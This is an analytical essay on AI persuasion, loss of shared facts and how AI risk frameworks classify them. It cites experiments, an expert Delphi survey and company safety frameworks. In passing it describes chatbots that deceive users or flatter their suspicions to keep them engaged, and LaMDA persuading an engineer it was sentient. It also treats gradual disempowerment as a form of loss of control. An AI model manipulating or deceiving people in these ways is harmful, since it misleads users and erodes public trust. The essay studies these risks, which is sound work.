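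After the elections, Simon and Altay restated the case in *Don't Panic Yet*, with more emphasis on how hard mass persuasion is. One of their examples is a campaign that showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

This evidence is strong on fake images and advertisements but weaker on chatbots. Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility of chatbots that form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". The 2024 elections also came before the models that beat champion debaters. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, said the results went against the prevailing view that political opinions are extremely hard to change.

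The skeptics' point about attention has held up better, and the researchers who found the large effects largely accept it. They paid their participants, who then gave a chatbot their attention for several minutes. If one adult in ten had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, and the effect faded as it did there, average opinion would differ by about 0.19 points several months later (0.1 × 1.9). That might decide a close election, but it would hardly destroy agreement on facts. The estimate would grow if people had such conversations every week and the effects added up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that election campaigns and secret propaganda efforts are reportedly already using AI to exchange texts with voters, so exposure is probably rising from a low base.

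### From changed minds to lost consensus

CAIS cites *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, to support the idea that people will retreat to a few trusted sources. Vaccari and Chadwick showed versions of a fake video of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. The video was more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to fool them, and that uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. This is decent evidence that fakes can cause distrust. But the experiment did not track where people went for news afterward, so the idea that they will retreat to a few sources is CAIS's own inference.

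Distrust may be a bigger danger than gullibility. A meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite in *Don't Panic Yet*, covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, found that people are good at telling true news from false but tend to doubt true news too much. This fits CAIS's description of people who dismiss anything unfamiliar as a possible lie better than its description of people who believe personalized lies. Some of this doubt could help reliable outlets. *Trusted News Sites May Benefit From AI Generated Fakes* reports on a working paper suggesting that these outlets could gain subscribers who are tired of sorting real news from fake.

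People also seem to agree fairly reliably on major events when trusted sources report the same thing. Simon and Altay note that people quickly accepted that Russia had attacked Ukraine in 2022 and that Queen Elizabeth II had died. Agreement is weaker when little is known. Within a week of the first attempt on Trump's life, half of a representative American sample had heard the claim that it was staged, and 11% believed it. Another 12% believed that Democratic operatives had planned the attempt. These are large minorities on a basic question of fact, but most Americans believed neither theory.

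Whether persuasive AI would enlarge such minorities depends partly on whom it persuades. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, chatbots worked best on people who opposed the candidate being promoted, so a one-sided campaign would tend to bring the two camps closer together, whether on a truth or a falsehood. Rival campaigns might cancel each other out, as Jones and Bergen also suggest, unless each camp heard mostly from systems that reinforced its own version of events. The experiments assigned people to a chatbot at random, so they cannot show whether people would choose such systems for themselves.

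## Is this a catastrophic risk, and is malicious use the right place for it?

No country has yet lost its shared facts to AI, so estimates of how likely that is and how bad it would be rest on judgment. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, collected such judgments from 272 experts on 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's anonymous reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

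### What the experts believe

Each expert could pick the three risks that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power. "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" came third with 22.1%, and "loss of consensus reality" tied for fourth with 21.6%. Some experts may have picked both, so the share who picked at least one is between 22% and 44%. The worry that CAIS raised in 2023 is now common among people who study AI risks.

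The experts also estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, but only for risks they said they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures.

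"False or misleading information", which covers falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, was among the five risks with the highest average severity, but disinformation and loss of consensus reality were not. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, with a confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. They then estimated the chances if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality were not among those five, so each was between 5% and 10%.

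Those numbers depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. On the study's scale, a "global breakdown of truth and trust" is catastrophic even if nobody dies, and so is permanent worldwide authoritarian rule. Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns rank only as "minor", the second-lowest level. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, which ran the study with the University of Queensland. An expert could therefore give loss of consensus reality a high score without believing that it would lead to war, a failed pandemic response or any of the other disasters in CAIS's argument.

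The percentages are also averages of what people believe, and nobody has a record of past cases to check them against, as weather forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that small changes to the scale's wording could move a risk above or below 10%. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with good forecasting records do. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the team was not claiming these things would definitely happen.

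It would be a mistake to treat the figures as frequencies. For example, if 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The experts did not give that estimate, and Saeri and colleagues caution against deriving it, because catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so a civil war that AI propaganda helped to start could count under disinformation, loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities.

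The experts' written comments suggest that they were not all rating the same thing. One who rated loss of consensus reality cited the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over Covid. Those harms come from human disagreement in general, and most would exist without AI. Another, writing about false information, thought the extra harm would be limited, because people already know little and believe misinformation from sources such as television. A third placed the threshold for a catastrophe at $20 billion, a fifth of the actual threshold. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the true probability is nearer 1% or 10%.

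### Whether safety frameworks count persuasion

AI companies have to judge how severe a risk is when they decide which abilities in a new model should trigger extra safeguards or delay its release. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act autonomously. The company dropped persuasion when it revised the framework in April 2025. Under the revised version, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions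 on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The EU had taken a similar step that July with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its description of manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions damage to democratic processes.

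OpenAI made its decision before most of the large persuasion experiments were published, but better measurements of persuasive power might not have changed it. A slow decline in agreement on facts causes no immediate deaths and is hard to value in money, so it fits OpenAI's criteria poorly however persuasive the models become. On the Delphi scale, the same decline is a catastrophe if it goes far enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which losses count, and evidence about chatbots cannot settle that. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe is loose enough to either include or exclude this decline.

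Like CAIS, Google DeepMind and the EU treat persuasive AI mainly as a problem of someone using a powerful model to manipulate other people. Both also examine models one at a time, so they can easily miss harm that comes from many ordinary systems, none of them especially manipulative.

### Harm without a culprit

The Delphi study used a different classification, which MIT researchers built from 74 earlier lists of AI risks. CAIS treats disinformation campaigns and loss of consensus reality together, but this classification puts the campaigns under "malicious actors & misuse" and loss of consensus reality under "misinformation". The definition of the latter doesn't mention an attacker. It describes personalized falsehoods from AI that leave people seeing only what fits their existing beliefs, which weakens social cohesion and politics. Persuasion also comes under a third category, "dangerous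 capabilities", which covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, an AI system's own misaligned goals or accident.

Burtell and Woodside had already left intent out of their 2023 definition of persuasion, because a system can change beliefs in ways its designers never wanted. Their clearest example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom the company asked in 2022 to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. After many conversations he concluded that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not wanted the chatbot to persuade anyone of that. He went public after Google put him on leave.

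One engineer's mistaken belief does little harm, but commercial incentives could produce similar effects in millions of people. Burtell and Woodside point out that companies have more reason to prevent obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, than plausible ones that users will not catch. Recommendation systems may also have an incentive to change people's tastes, since users with extreme views can be easier to predict. Over time, people might come to hold whatever beliefs make them more predictable or profitable customers. The evidence for this was thin in 2023. Berkeley researchers had shown in simulations that a recommendation system could shift preferences away from how they would naturally develop, but Burtell and Woodside said it was unclear whether this happened in practice.

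Woodside, at least, knew of this argument when he and his CAIS co-authors put persuasion under malicious use.

Other writers have since focused on gradual change. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats epistemic erosion, the slow decline of a society's ability to work out what is true, as a systemic risk, separate from misuse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which one event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In these, many smaller harms, including manipulation and loss of trust, weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down. On her account, disinformation would be one of several causes, so asking whether it alone could cause a catastrophe is the wrong test.

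In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further and describe a loss of control in which every step could be voluntary. As Saeri and colleagues summarize the argument, power is spread as widely as it is today because economies, states and cultures need human labor, thought and consent. If AI replaces these, strikes, consumer choices and votes lose some of their force. Applied to shared beliefs, the argument implies that people would stop shaping public debate if machines wrote and selected most of what they read, even if nobody lied.

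CAIS can reasonably defend putting this risk under malicious use. Its categories name causes so that people can act on them, and governments can investigate, punish or cut off a propagandist, while "many small choices" gives them no such target. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that the four kinds of risk interact, and they do not claim that each harm has only one source. The experimental evidence partly supports them too. In nearly all of the persuasion experiments, researchers told a chatbot what to argue for, which is closer to deliberate propaganda than to accidental drift. There is much less evidence that chatbots without such instructions are making a society's beliefs diverge.

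Even so, malicious use is too narrow a category for the harm that CAIS describes. It fits the first part of the argument, in which someone aims persuasive AI at the public, but fits the last part poorly, because people can retreat into separate enclaves and stop trusting outsiders whether their chatbots are used for propaganda or merely designed to keep them engaged. The MIT classification is better because it lists influence campaigns and the loss of shared reality separately, and either could occur without the other. The 2022 category of eroded epistemics was also broad enough to include both.

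### What the choice changes in practice

The survey's malicious-use chapter ends with suggestions for biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous systems, research on using AI to detect threats such as disinformation campaigns, and legal liability for developers. The textbook version of the chapter omits these suggestions, so it discusses persuasive AI without offering remedies.

A company can restrict access, for example, by offering a powerful model only through its own servers and screening its customers. That could stop a known propaganda firm from using the best models, though a small free model with some extra work can already match the persuasiveness of a commercial one from 2024. If nobody intends harm, screening does almost nothing, because the users are ordinary customers and the company is selling the product as designed.

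A stricter version would ban persuasive AI itself. Burtell and Woodside doubted that this could work, because almost anything can persuade. They give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving foreigners' opinion of the country. A ban that covered every form of persuasion would prohibit a large share of AI, while a narrower one would be full of loopholes. If only a few trusted governments or companies could use the technology, countries would be unlikely to trust each other with it.

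Detection also works best against deliberate, coordinated campaigns, which may leave traces such as thousands of accounts posting similar claims within an hour. A million separate conversations in which chatbots flatter their users' suspicions would leave no such pattern. Burtell and Woodside discuss using one AI system to check what another has said and warn the user about false or deceptive claims. This would not depend on finding a campaign, and it could catch honest mistakes as well as lies. But it would also make people more dependent on automated fact-checkers, which is one of the dangers CAIS describes.

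Liability is the most promising of the three when there is no culprit, because courts can hold a company responsible for a harmful product regardless of intent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove negligence. Someone who lost their savings after a chatbot deceived them could at least try to sue. The loss of shared facts is much harder to bring to court, because it harms everyone slightly and no plaintiff could show which conversation with which chatbot caused it. Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case over AI that had succeeded by 2023.

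Existing consumer law also has a gap. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, ignores "puffery," such as a claim that a product is the best ever, presumably because customers recognize it as sales talk. Burtell and Woodside note that people might take the same words seriously from an AI assistant they trust. A regulator could change the puffery rule without having to show that anyone meant to deceive.

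Rules about what AI systems say would also apply regardless of motive. Burtell and Woodside discuss a proposed "narrow" standard of truthfulness, under which a system must avoid statements that it could feasibly have recognized as probably false. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, an instruction to be accurate mainly weakened the case for false theories, which suggests that such a standard could help. But a system could still mislead people with true statements. A broader standard would cover that, but it is harder to define and enforce. Requiring AI systems to identify themselves is easier, but people may still be persuaded by a system they know is a machine, and most participants in the experiments knew or could guess that they were talking to one.

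Warnings about persuasive AI can also do harm. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that people who guard themselves against persuasive AI will end up rejecting new ideas that are true. That would matter most if AI were producing many important discoveries, some of which would sound as strange as conspiracy theories. People already tend to doubt true news too much, and a public campaign that described chatbots as weapons could make this worse. The malicious-use framing makes this mistake easier because it encourages people to treat a source that is usually right with the suspicion they would sensibly have for an attacker.

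Some of the Delphi experts focused instead on "deployers", the companies that put AI into products. One held them primarily responsible for the loss of consensus reality, because they choose what a system shows by default, how it ranks content and whom it targets, and they profit when people stay engaged. Another thought that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could do more by changing how they offer their products than by changing how they build their models, for example by limiting access for vulnerable people. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which remedies would work, so these are individual opinions. But they concern decisions that companies already make about ordinary products, and a regulator could examine those decisions without first identifying someone who uses AI to spread propaganda.
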